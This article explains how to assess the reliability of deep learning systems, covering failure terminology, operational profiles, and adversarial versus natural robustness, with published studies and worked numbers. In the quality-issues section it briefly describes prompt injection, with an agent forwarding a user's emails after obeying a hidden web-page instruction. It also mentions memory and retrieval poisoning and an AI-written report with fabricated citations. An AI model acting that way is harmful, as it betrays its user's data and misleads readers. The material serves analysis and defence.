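# Evaluating the Reliability of Deep Learning Systems in Ordinary Use

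## What a deep learning system is and what it means for one to be reliable

Deep learning is a way of making software by fitting a program's behaviour to examples instead of writing out its rules. The result of this training is a neural network, a very long formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Small networks have thousands of weights, and large ones have hundreds of billions. A deep learning system is a trained network together with the data feeds, software, hardware and people around it. Such systems read medical scans, steer cars, answer customers' questions and write code.

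Reliability is the ability to perform an intended function without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated period or number of uses. Engineers applied this idea to bridges and computer chips long before they applied it to neural networks. A deep learning system can fail without being attacked, for example because of fog, a worn sensor, or a renamed database column. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed the 126 incidents then in a public database of AI incidents and linked 72 to reliability, 29 of which involved deaths or injuries. These counts can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the database collects news stories and doesn't record how much the systems were used without incident.

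### Classifiers, language models and agents

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, a classifier that sorts photographs of road signs receives each photograph as a grid of numbers, which give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. It repeats these steps on the results, layer after layer, and is called "deep" because it has many layers. The final layer produces one score for each kind of sign, and the software reports the kind with the highest score.

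Before training, the weights are random and so are the answers. Developers then feed in photographs for which they know the correct answer, called the ground truth, usually because a person looked at the picture. For each photograph they compute a number, the loss, which is high when the correct category got a low score. They shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeat this millions of times, without anyone writing down what a stop sign looks like.

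A network with enough weights can memorise the right answers for its training photographs and still do badly on new ones. Developers therefore measure accuracy on a test set of photographs that were not used in training. If the classifier gets 9,900 of 10,000 test photographs right, its accuracy is 99%.

Language models use the same method to predict which fragment of text comes next, with the possible fragments as the categories. The model produces a whole answer by repeating the prediction, adding each new fragment to the text. The software usually picks each fragment partly at random, so the same request can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. It may search the web, run code, change a database or send a message.

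The network is only one of the parts that can fail, especially in an agent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant whose software retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. Someone who tested each part separately might find no fault.

### Fault, error and failure

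The standard terms for the links in such a chain of events come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which covers computing in general. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

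Suppose the training photographs for the road-sign classifier included no snow-covered signs. That gap is a fault, and it can lie dormant until the first snowfall activates it. The network then scores "speed limit" highest for a stop sign, and the car's computer holds a wrong value, which is an error. The error may do no harm, because the car's map may show a stop sign at that junction and override the camera, or the car may already be standing still. The service fails only if the car drives through the junction without stopping.

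Whether a wrong output counts as an error or a failure depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. The classifier, taken as a system by itself, failed when it output the wrong sign, but if the system is the whole car, that output was an error that a later check could still catch. Machine-learning researchers use "error" more loosely, for any wrong answer from a model. This does little harm as long as we remember that a wrong answer inside a system is not yet a failure of the system.

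Avižienis and colleagues define failure by the system's function, meaning what it is for, rather than by the written specification of that function. A system can meet its specification and still fail its users, in which case the specification itself contained the fault. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". This is normal for deep learning. Classifiers and chatbots generally give wrong answers in the same form as right ones, without any warning. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, which led to a case before a Canadian tribunal, a monitor that checked only for crashes and timeouts would not have detected the error.

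### Conditions and duration

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as "continuity of correct service". Engineers measure it as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. This is the standard definition, given by Lyu in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1996 handbook on software reliability. A reliability figure thus has no meaning until someone has specified what counts as a failure, how long the system must run and in what environment.

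The period can be measured in units of use instead of clock time. Lyu allows program runs or transactions as the unit, and Hong and colleagues propose the number of calls to the algorithm, or miles for a self-driving car. Such units suit neural networks because they do not wear out. A fixed network does not degrade while it sits idle, but each use is another chance for it to fail.

Duration also separates reliability from availability, the chance that a system is working when someone needs it. Lyu computes availability as the mean time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to repair. A transcription service that crashes once an hour and restarts in a second has an availability of 3,600/3,601, or 99.97%, but it is unreliable for a surgeon who dictates notes through a four-hour operation, because it would crash about four times in that period.

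The environment includes temperature and vibration, which affect a network's hardware as they do any machine. Hong and colleagues add that, for trained systems, the training data also help define the environment. An object of a kind that never appeared in training is therefore outside the intended operating conditions, even if it is in the middle of the road in mild weather.

### The operational profile

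Conditions also differ in how often they occur. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, gave software engineers a tool for describing this, the operational profile, which he called "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". For a conventional program, the profile lists the operations it can carry out and the probability of each. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) expresses the same idea in statistical terms, with the software tester sampling from a population of all scenarios of use, including rare and exceptional ones, each with its true frequency. For a classifier, the profile is a probability distribution over inputs, which gives the probability that each possible photograph will be the next one.

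A network's error rate can depend heavily on the conditions in which it is used. Suppose the road-sign classifier is wrong on 0.5% of photographs taken in dry weather and on 10% of those taken in rain or snow. In a town where 5% of photographs are taken in rain or snow, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 1%. If the same cars move to a town where that share is 40%, the rate rises to 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 10%, or 4.3%, although the network is unchanged. Lyu noted the same effect in ordinary software, whose reliability can fall when the way people use it changes abruptly.

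Test accuracy also depends on a profile, which is the mixture of inputs in the test set. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, point out that test accuracy estimates the error rate in use only if the test set statistically represents the operational profile. They doubt that this generally holds, because developers tend to collect balanced data so that a model does well in every category. A test set with equal numbers of wet and dry photographs would give the classifier an error rate of 5.25%, which differs from its error rate in either town.

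### Why accuracy is not reliability

Suppose the test set does match the profile, and accuracy is 99%. The system then has a 99% chance of being right on one use, but reliability concerns a run of uses. If errors are independent, meaning that an error on one road sign doesn't change the chance of an error on the next, the chance of *n* uses without an error is the accuracy raised to the power *n*. For 100 signs that is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of having made no errors drops below one half at the 69th sign.

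| Number of uses | Chance of no error at 99% accuracy | Chance of no error at 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Over 100 uses, a system that is 99% accurate will usually make at least one error, while one that is 99.9% accurate will usually make none, even though their scores on a test set look almost the same.

Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, an accuracy of 99% is compatible with any chance between 0 and 99% of getting through 100 uses without an error. Suppose one driver in a hundred lives in a district where the signs have an unusual design and the classifier gets every one of them wrong, while for all other drivers it is always right. If all drivers pass the same number of signs, accuracy is still 99%, but a driver chosen at random has a 99% chance of passing 100 signs without an error.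 Suppose instead that a camera glitch spoils exactly every hundredth photograph and the classifier gets only those wrong. Accuracy is again 99%, but every run of 100 photographs contains an error.

When errors cluster on certain users, places or days, the average chance of a clean run goes up, as it did for the drivers. But backups help less when their errors fall on the same inputs. Two classifiers with independent errors, each wrong 1% of the time, would both be wrong on only one input in 10,000. Two copies of one network are wrong on the same inputs, so both would be wrong on one in 100. Avižienis and colleagues call it a common-mode failure when similar errors make several parts fail together. Lyu analyzes a real military system with this problem. One subsystem had three hardware modules and could run on any two, which raised its mean time to failure from 387 hours to about 50,000. All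 three modules ran identical software, however, so the redundancy gave no protection against a software fault. Including the predicted software failures in the calculation cut the whole system's mean time to failure from 125.9 hours to 11.9 minutes of processor time. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the separate reliabilities of agents in a team without evidence that they fail independently, because experiments have found that agents built on one model tend to fail together.

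The pattern of errors also affects what an operator can do about them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. The operator can assign a person to the tasks the first agent fails, but with the second has to check every result or run each task more than once. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Their measure of reliability is a composite score, not the probability that a run succeeds, but the result suggests that a rise in accuracy is poor evidence of a similar rise in reliability.

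### What a reliability claim needs

Pan and colleagues hold that a claim of reliability means something only when it comes with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. "The sign reader is 99% reliable" has none of these. A usable claim would be, for example, that fewer than one sign in 1,000 leads the car into a wrong manoeuvre on paved roads in daylight, with this camera and software version, according to a record of 200,000 signs that people checked between March and June.

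Pan and colleagues define failure to include more than wrong results. An agent that finishes its task has still failed if it breached privacy or took an action it had no permission for. They accept it as correct behavior when a system detects a gap in its information and passes the case to a person. They also count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure. This is harder to accept, because the user received the correct answer, which may well be correct service by the test of Avižienis and colleagues. The stricter rule makes sense as a precaution, since invalid reasoning that led to a correct answer once may not do so again. But an assessor who applies it has to judge a model's written reasoning, and Pan and colleagues concede that a model may write this text after the fact, so it may not show how the model reached the answer.

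Evidence of reliability also applies only to the exact configuration that engineers tested, so Pan and colleagues want engineers to record any change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest the affected parts.

### Why older software methods do not carry over directly

Reliability engineering for conventional software relies on repeated testing and repair. Testers run the program until it fails, a programmer traces the failure to a fault in the code and fixes the fault, and the failure rate falls. Lyu's handbook describes statistical models that extrapolate this decline to predict how much more testing a program needs.

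Tracing an error to its source mostly doesn't work with a neural network, because the behaviour comes from the joint effect of all the weights and no single line of code makes the network ignore snow. An engineer can guess that the training set lacked snowy photographs, add some and train again. But retraining also changes weights that every other answer depends on, so it may fix errors on snowy roads and introduce new ones on dry roads.

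A deep learning system also lacks a complete specification. According to Lyu, testers can judge a program's output against either its specification or what users take the correct values to be. A requirement to "recognise stop signs" can be written down, but no document defines which grids of pixels are stop signs, so testers have to rely on people's judgement. A tester of payroll software can compute the right answers and compare thousands of results automatically, but someone has to look at each photograph to test the sign classifier. Checking 10,000 photographs at ten seconds each takes about 28 hours, and each medical scan takes a specialist far longer. Software testers call this lack of a ready source of correct answers the oracle problem.

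Labelled test images can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take more than 10^7,000 forms. A correct answer on one image also does not guarantee a correct answer on similar images, because a slight alteration, as in an adversarial example, can change the result. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reliability models designed for traditional software do not account for these features. Some of those models start from prior knowledge about the program, which is hard to obtain for a network. Others rely on test results alone and need a very large sample to show with confidence that an error is rare.

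Pan and colleagues are more optimistic about the established methods. They think these still work once engineers reinterpret the terms, with retraining taking the place of repair, and miles, task-hours or tool calls taking the place of operating time. The two positions overlap, because Zhao and colleagues also keep the operational profile and the probability of failure at the centre of their method. Neither group has found an easy way to get enough correct answers to check a system against.

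## How reliability differs from resistance to attack

Much of the research on failures of neural networks concerns attacks, in which someone takes an input that a model handles correctly and searches for a slight change that makes the model go wrong. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep answering correctly under such attacks. A model can have high adversarial robustness and low reliability, or the reverse, although the two are easy to confuse because both concern wrong answers.

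### Adversarial examples and norm balls

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually on purpose, so that the model gets it wrong. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) defines the term formally. If the model classifies an input *x* correctly, a second input *x′* is an adversarial example when it lies within a fixed distance ε of *x* and the model misclassifies it.

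The inputs within that distance of *x* form a region called a norm ball, because a norm is a rule for measuring distance. Under one common rule, the distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a limit of 4/255 lets each value change by at most four steps, which a person would hardly notice.

The ball has to be small, because a large enough change would turn a picture of a stop sign into a picture of something else, and then a new answer would be correct. Zhao and colleagues cite measurements on real image datasets suggesting that the usual balls are small enough. Half the smallest distance between two images of different classes was typically three to seven times the ball's radius. A dataset holds only a sample of possible images, so these measurements support the assumption but don't prove it.

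Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, point out that the alteration in an adversarial example can come from a natural disturbance as well as from an attacker. Some attacks also go outside the norm ball. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, give the example of adding sunglasses to a picture of a face, which changes some pixels a great deal. They use the term "non-adversarial robustness" for the ability to cope with changes that arise without malice, such as heavy snow on traffic signs where it rarely snows. Snow also changes pixels by far more than four steps, so a model that is safe everywhere inside the ball may still misread a snowy sign.

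### Three ways to count wrong answers

In worst-case robustness, an input fails if the ball around it contains even one adversarial example, however unlikely that example is. A model's score is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example nearby.

A ball holds too many images to test them all, so researchers search it for adversarial examples for a limited time. If they find one, the model has failed on that input, but they may miss one that exists. The published score is therefore an upper bound on the true score, and a better search may lower it. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound for some inputs, but Mu and Lim report that the gap between the bounds is often large.

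Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the model answers correctly on an altered input picked at random from the ball around the original input. A rare adversarial example lowers this chance only slightly. The result depends on how likely each alteration is to be picked, so researchers have to assume a distribution, for instance that all alterations are equally likely.

The probability of misclassification per input covers everything the system will meet in use. Zhao and colleagues write it as

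λ = ∫ I(*x*) Op(*x*) d*x*

where I(*x*) is 1 if the model gets input *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Op(*x*) is the probability density of *x* under the operational profile. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong. Of the three quantities, this is the one that measures reliability.

Probabilistic robustness, probability of misclassification and worst-case robustness can differ greatly for the same model. Suppose every photograph a classifier will be given lies in some ball, and the classifier gets one image in 10,000 wrong in every ball. If all images in a ball are equally likely, its probabilistic robustness is 99.99% and its probability of misclassification is 0.01%. Its worst-case robustness is zero because every ball contains an image it misclassifies.

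Real models come close to this. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models that developers had trained in different ways. One of them, an ordinary network for sorting small photographs into ten categories, got 94.85% of unaltered test photographs right. Under attack it got none right, yet it kept the right answer 97.64% of the time when the experimenters added slight random noise to photographs it had classified correctly.

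Zhang and colleagues also tested adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images altered to make it fail. This raised both kinds of robustness, and they describe the gain in probabilistic robustness as coming "for free". However, accuracy fell to between 74.0% and 87.6%, depending on the variant. The probabilistic score doesn't reflect this loss, because it covers only the photographs that a model gets right before noise is added. Multiplying that score by accuracy gives the share of all test photographs that a model gets right both before and after the noise. The table shows this share for three of their models. Noise levels are the largest possible change to a pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

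| Training | Right without noise | Right under the most damaging attack | Right before and after noise of 0.03 | Noise of 0.08 | Noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | about 0% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

The adversarially trained model is by far the worst of the three with light noise and the best with heavy noise. Which model is most reliable therefore depends on how much noise the cameras in use produce, which no attack test can measure. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random noise, since adversarial training already helps so much. The table is evidence against this for systems with good cameras, which produce little noise.

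### Stable wrong answers

Some definitions of robustness require only that the answer stay the same throughout the ball. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical classifier that answers "dog" for every input. It is perfectly robust under these definitions because no alteration can change its answer, but if a tenth of the photographs in use show dogs, it is wrong 90% of the time.

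Their remedy is to count stability only around the correct answer, a property they call astuteness. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about inputs on which a model is "robustly wrong", and leave misclassified inputs out of their probabilistic scores. Other measures count such inputs as failures. Suppose a model classifies 60 of 100 photographs correctly, and slight noise never changes any of its answers. It scores 100% if we leave out the 40 misclassified photographs and 60% if we count them as failures. Mu and Lim note that researchers have never agreed on which measure represents robustness, so a robustness score is hard to interpret without its definition.

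Real models have a milder form of the dog classifier's problem. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared people's judgements with those of models built to resist attack, including 17 from RobustBench, a public benchmark of such models. A model could meet the robustness criterion and still draw the boundaries between categories in quite different places from people. The result covers only alterations of up to 4/255 per pixel value, and the models differed in too many ways to show what caused the mismatch. The correct answer for a photograph is usually whatever people say it shows, so a robust model with a misplaced boundary will make errors that persist when the photograph is slightly altered.

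Astuteness also differs from reliability because it applies to one region at a time. A model may be astute around every daylight photograph in a test set and still fail in fog. Zhao and colleagues therefore weight their regional estimates by the operational profile.

### Operational adversarial examples

The profile also affects which adversarial examples are worth finding. In their paper on detecting them, Zhao and colleagues define operational adversarial examples as those that are relatively likely to occur in future use. This is stricter than requiring them to look realistic. A stop sign half covered in hailstones is realistic, but a car in Dubai will hardly ever encounter one.

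An analysis of some conventional software systems found that about a third of the bugs would each take 5,000 years of normal use to appear. Fixing such bugs does almost nothing for users. The same reasoning applies to a classifier. Suppose testers find 100 kinds of adversarial example, of which 95 each occur once in ten billion inputs and five each occur once in 100,000. Fixing the 95 would lower the failure rate by about one in 100 million, while fixing the five would lower it by one in 20,000. A tester who reported only the number of failures found would make fixing the 95 look 19 times as valuable as fixing the five.

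Drawing test inputs at random from the profile would give each failure its proper weight, but it finds failures slowly when most inputs cause none. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise in which testers start from inputs that are both common in use and likely to cause failures, then search around each one for wrong answers, making only changes that look natural. Developers retrain the model on what the testers found and estimate its reliability again, repeating the cycle until the estimate is high enough.

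This was an initial design in 2021, and it depends on knowing the profile. Nobody can state the probability of every possible image, so within a small region the design uses an image's naturalness as a stand-in for its probability. This is a weakness because two natural-looking images can differ greatly in how often they occur.

### When the less robust model is more reliable

Two models can rank in opposite orders on attack resistance and reliability. In an invented example, an attack never changes Model A's answer, but the model misreads 30% of foggy images, which make up 5% of ordinary use. Model B reads every ordinary image correctly, foggy or not, but misreads every attacked one.

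Model A's failure rate is 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5%. This stays the same however many images attackers alter, provided fog is as common among attacked images as among the rest. Model B's failure rate is the share of images that attackers alter. So B is more reliable than A when attackers alter less than 1.5% of images.

| Share of inputs under attack | Errors by A in 100,000 images | Errors by B in 100,000 images |
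|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,500 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1,500 | 100 |
| 1.5% | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 5% | 1,500 | 5,000 |

A test of worst-case robustness would rank A above B in every row. But a buyer with no reason to expect attacks should choose B, even though every attack on B succeeds.

The break-even point holds only if all errors are equally harmful. An attacker can pick the junction where a missed stop sign does the most harm, whereas fog isn't targeted. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an error in fog, the models cause equal harm when attackers alter only 0.15% of images.

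### Whether attacks belong in reliability

Researchers who measure reliability disagree about whether attacks should count. Rabanser and colleagues limit reliability to how an agent behaves "under natural variation and incidental faults" and do not evaluate attacks. But robustness is one of their four dimensions of reliability, and they list prompt injection among the known robustness problems. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that a language model will read. Their exclusion of attacks seems to be a decision about what to measure more than a claim that attacks have nothing to do with reliability.

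Zhao and colleagues exclude attacks from their work on operational adversarial examples and consider only natural disturbances, because attackers' behaviour is hard to describe and predict as a probability distribution over inputs. Reliability is a probability, and calculating it requires a distribution of inputs. A camera maker can record how often fog occurs, but last year's records are little help in predicting what an attacker will try next year.

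*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, makes adversarial robustness one of five properties of a reliable system. The other four are accuracy on familiar kinds of data, robustness to distribution shift, calibration, and the ability to flag inputs outside the system's domain. Corso and colleagues chose the five by reviewing regulations and official guidance on AI systems, which call for security as well as accuracy. They also argue that an attack, like a change in the environment, can stop a component from doing its job. If a car runs a stop sign, its passenger suffers the same failure whether snow or a vandal altered the sign.

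Pan and colleagues take a position between these two. They include expected adversarial conditions in the statement of operating conditions that every reliability claim needs, alongside the intended users and kinds of input. Whether attacks count then depends on the claim. The maker of a road-sign reader might reasonably exclude deliberate tampering and say so, but the maker of a spam filter could not, because people trying to get past the filter are a normal part of its use. The same is increasingly true of agents that read web pages and documents from strangers. Pan and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can steer what an agent does later by planting material in its memory or in the documents it retrieves.

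Engineers often test hardware under unusual stress to make it fail sooner. Pan and colleagues list adversarial inputs among the stresses that could do this for AI, including systems that nobody is expected to attack. This may well reveal weaknesses that ordinary testing would take years to find. But the failure rate under such stress differs from the rate in ordinary use, so estimating one from the other requires a rule that relates them.

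Someone might object that the dispute is unnecessary because an attacker only changes the operational profile. Attacked images are inputs like any others, so if they make up 2% of the system's inputs, the profile should give them a probability of 2%, and the formula for λ works as before. The comparison of models A and B treated attacked images this way.

The objection is mathematically correct, but the profile is hard to estimate when someone is attacking the model. Fog doesn't become more common because a model handles it badly, whereas an attacker who discovers that model B always fails has a reason to attack it more often. The profile then depends on the model's own weaknesses, and it can change as soon as someone learns of one or a developer fixes one. An attacker can also try repeatedly, so a 10% error rate on attacked inputs, though accurate, badly understates the danger. If each attempt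 is independent of the others, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, chance of at least one success.

Pan and colleagues' approach is therefore the most workable of the three, as long as the stated conditions are specific. "Adversarial conditions" covers attackers ranging from a teenager with a sticker to a well-funded group with a copy of the model. Anyone making a claim that includes attacks should state what attackers can alter, what they know about the system and how many attempts they get. The result is best reported separately from the failure rate in ordinary use, because neither figure can substitute for the other. Corso and colleagues found that their five measures were largely independent.

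### Whether artificial robustness carries over to natural changes

Adversarial robustness would still be a useful guide to reliability if models that resist artificial changes also coped well with natural ones. Testing would then take much less work, because a program can add noise or simulated fog to a million labelled photographs overnight, while testing on real fog requires someone to wait for it, photograph it and label the pictures.

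The largest early test, reported in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), had discouraging results. It ran 204 models under 213 test conditions. All the models classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use as a standard test. Some conditions used artificial changes, such as noise, simulated weather and attacks. Others used unmodified images from new sources, including ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers had collected to resemble the original.

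A model that is better in general will usually do better on any test set, which can look like robustness. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed one, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the changed test that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy tend to reach. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test tend to score 68% on the new one. A model that goes from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of 7 percentage points.

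Effective robustness to artificial changes was at most weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2's new photographs. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions and −0.05 for attacks, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Resistance to attack was therefore practically useless for predicting how a model would do on the new photographs.

Adversarial training did help with some natural changes. When the test used neighbouring frames of a video, which look almost the same to a person, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But the benefit mostly disappeared in absolute terms. Accuracy on the hardest frames was on average 8.5 points lower on the first dataset and 0.7 points lower on the second than for the same kind of network without adversarial training. The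 benefit was clearer on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where one adversarially trained model scored 5.7 points higher than its counterpart without adversarial training. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural changes, and it did not always work.

These models date from 2020 or earlier, and later findings are somewhat more favorable to artificial tests. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites follow-up work that found a much stronger link between robustness to artificial changes and robustness to natural ones when researchers tested a broad range of artificial changes together. Its own experiments use 23 kinds of artificial change and no natural ones, so they can't confirm this.

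*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) directly compares artificial and real corruptions of street scenes. The researchers took models that label every pixel of a picture as road, car, person and so on, and tested them on clear photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption added, then on real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. Average scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.759, and the researchers concluded that artificial corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones when comparing models.

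The results for single conditions were much less even.

| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. Simulated snow worked best, although it looks different from real snow. How realistic a simulation looks is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness.

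The overall correlation of 0.759 also conflicts less directly with the weak correlations of 2020 than it may seem to. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, so a model that was simply better at interpreting street scenes would have scored higher on both tests, an effect Taori and colleagues had removed. A correlation shows only that models rank in a similar order, not how often any of them will fail in real snow, which a reliability claim has to include.

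The street-scene study tested corruptions but no attacks, so it doesn't show that resistance to attack predicts reliability. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested both on 55 ImageNet models and reported an inherent trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among models with the same architecture. As in 2020, more training data improved natural robustness.

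One explanation for the trade-off involves spurious features, which are clues that correlate with the right answer in the training data without determining it. In a well-known set of bird photographs, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, so a network can score well by relying on the background and then fail on a duck in a field. Earlier research found that adversarial training can make a model rely more on such clues. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) works out when this happens in a simplified setting with one genuine feature and one spurious one. The researchers trained a simple classifier, used it to produce altered training data, trained a second classifier on those data, and tested it where the spurious clue no longer helped.

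The alterations could either help or harm the second classifier. When the spurious feature was much easier to learn and matched the answer in nearly all the training data, they made the classifier rely on it more. When the match was only moderate, alterations with a limit on the change to each input value made the classifier more robust to the shift. These alterations also helped on heavily skewed data if the genuine feature was easy to learn. Wang and colleagues checked the theory only on artificial data, and real networks are far more complicated than their classifiers. But if whether the alterations help depends on the training data even in such a simple case, a developer who has made a model resistant to attack cannot assume that it now copes better or worse with fog, and has to test it on photographs of fog.

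## Which failures count as quality issues

A quality issue is a weakness that makes a system fail, or fail more often, in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to make it fail. A system fails when people don't get the service they should have. A system that misses stop signs because its camera lens is fogged has a quality issue, but a sticker that a vandal designed to fool the camera is an attack. Honest mistakes by users count as ordinary use, so a system that fails because a nurse uploaded a scan upside down also has a quality issue.

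### Four hard cases

An invented citation is a quality issue if the reader needed a real one. Pan and colleagues cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to works that don't exist and a fabricated court quotation, apparently written by AI, though nobody had attacked the system. Whether an output is a failure depends on what the service is for. A government report needs sources that readers can look up, so plausible text isn't enough. The same kind of output would be correct for a novelist who asks for a fictional scholar's list of publications.

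A slow answer counts as a quality issue when speed is part of the service. A road-sign reader that recognises a stop sign after the car has crossed the junction has failed, even though its answer was right. The limit is less clear for a chatbot, since few users could say how long is too long. Providers don't always distinguish slow answers from bad ones. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), an early notice to customers about a problem on October 27, reported "degraded performance" without indicating whether answers had become worse or only slower.

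Unequal error rates between groups are harder to see, because no single error reveals them. Suppose a program that checks photographs of moles is wrong for 1% of patients with light skin, who make up 90% of its patients, and for 11% of patients with dark skin, who make up the other 10%. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%, or 2%. Each wrong result is a failure, and the weakness that causes the gap is a quality issue because it makes the program fail far more often for patients with dark skin in ordinary use. An operator who knows only the overall rate has to count errors separately for each group to find it.

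Prompt injection is an attack, but the weakness it exploits is a quality issue because it also causes failures without an attacker. If an agent looking for a hotel obeys an instruction hidden in a web page and forwards the user's emails, that is an attack, because whoever planted the instruction wanted this to happen. The attack works because the agent can't reliably tell its user's instructions from other text. The same weakness may lead an agent repairing a laptop to read a forum post and run a command that its writer meant for a different machine.

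### What practitioners report

People who build these systems use the term more broadly. Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, interviewed 42 practitioners and analysed 36 of the interviews, excluding three people who had never worked on such a system, two whom the interviewers could not understand and one with less than a year's experience. They identified 18 recurring issues in six groups, then asked other practitioners to rate how often they met each issue, from 1 (never) to 5 (frequently). They kept the 21 questionnaires from people with at least three years' experience.

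The table counts ratings of 4 and 5 as "frequent", as Côté and colleagues did. Respondents could skip questions.

| Group | Issue | Rated it frequent | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Misleading results from tests before release | 11 | 20 or 21 |
| | Choosing a measure of business success | 13 | 20 |
| | Simulating the setting where the model will run | 12 | 19 |
| | Judging the quality of a dataset | 10 | 12 |
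| Explanation | Explaining predictions to non-experts | 11 | 21 |
| | Explanations that make no sense | 8 | 21 |
| Debugging | Reproducing bugs when data sources change | 4 | 19 |
| | Debugging systems that process data as a stream | 4 | 18 |
| | Tracing bugs into data that other teams manage | 12 | 20 |
| Efficiency | Training that uses too many resources | 7 | 21 |
| | Slow answers | 4 | 21 |
| | Models that need too much memory | 4 | 20 |
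| Maintenance | Poorly documented data | 9 | 21 |
| | Poorly documented models | 7 | 21 |
| | Managing software libraries | 9 | 21 |
| Reliability | Drift | 12 | 21 |
| | Outside data providers | 14 | 21 |
| | Brittle data pipelines | 10 | 21 |

The published counts for the first row add up to 22 people, one more than the 21 respondents, so that figure may be slightly wrong. Judging a dataset has the highest share of "frequent" ratings, but nine respondents skipped that question.

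Several of the 18 issues don't meet the definition of a quality issue given above. Expensive training doesn't by itself make the system fail. Difficult debugging mostly makes an existing fault last longer. Poor explanations cause a failure only if explanations are part of the service, as they may be for a bank that has to give reasons for refusing a loan.

The ratings measure how often practitioners encounter each kind of problem, not how often systems fail. A third of the interviewees worked for MoovAI, the researchers' partner, a Montreal company that develops tools for checking models. The interviews took place between July 2022 and February 2023, before language-model agents came into wide use. They covered machine learning in general, including models much simpler than neural networks.

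None of the 18 issues listed by Côté and colleagues concerns unequal treatment, although they mention an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon that rejected women's applications more often than men's. No interviewee described a problem that fitted their category of "unintended bias in data". This is only weak evidence that such problems are rare, because teams soon notice a missing data feed but won't notice that error rates differ between groups if they never compare them.

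### Drift, outside data and brittle pipelines

Côté and colleagues list three issues under reliability, all of which originate in the data. One is drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to the right answer. Teams usually retrain on recent data, but this isn't always possible. One interviewee recalled that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, her team knew the data had changed but had to wait for enough new data to retrain.

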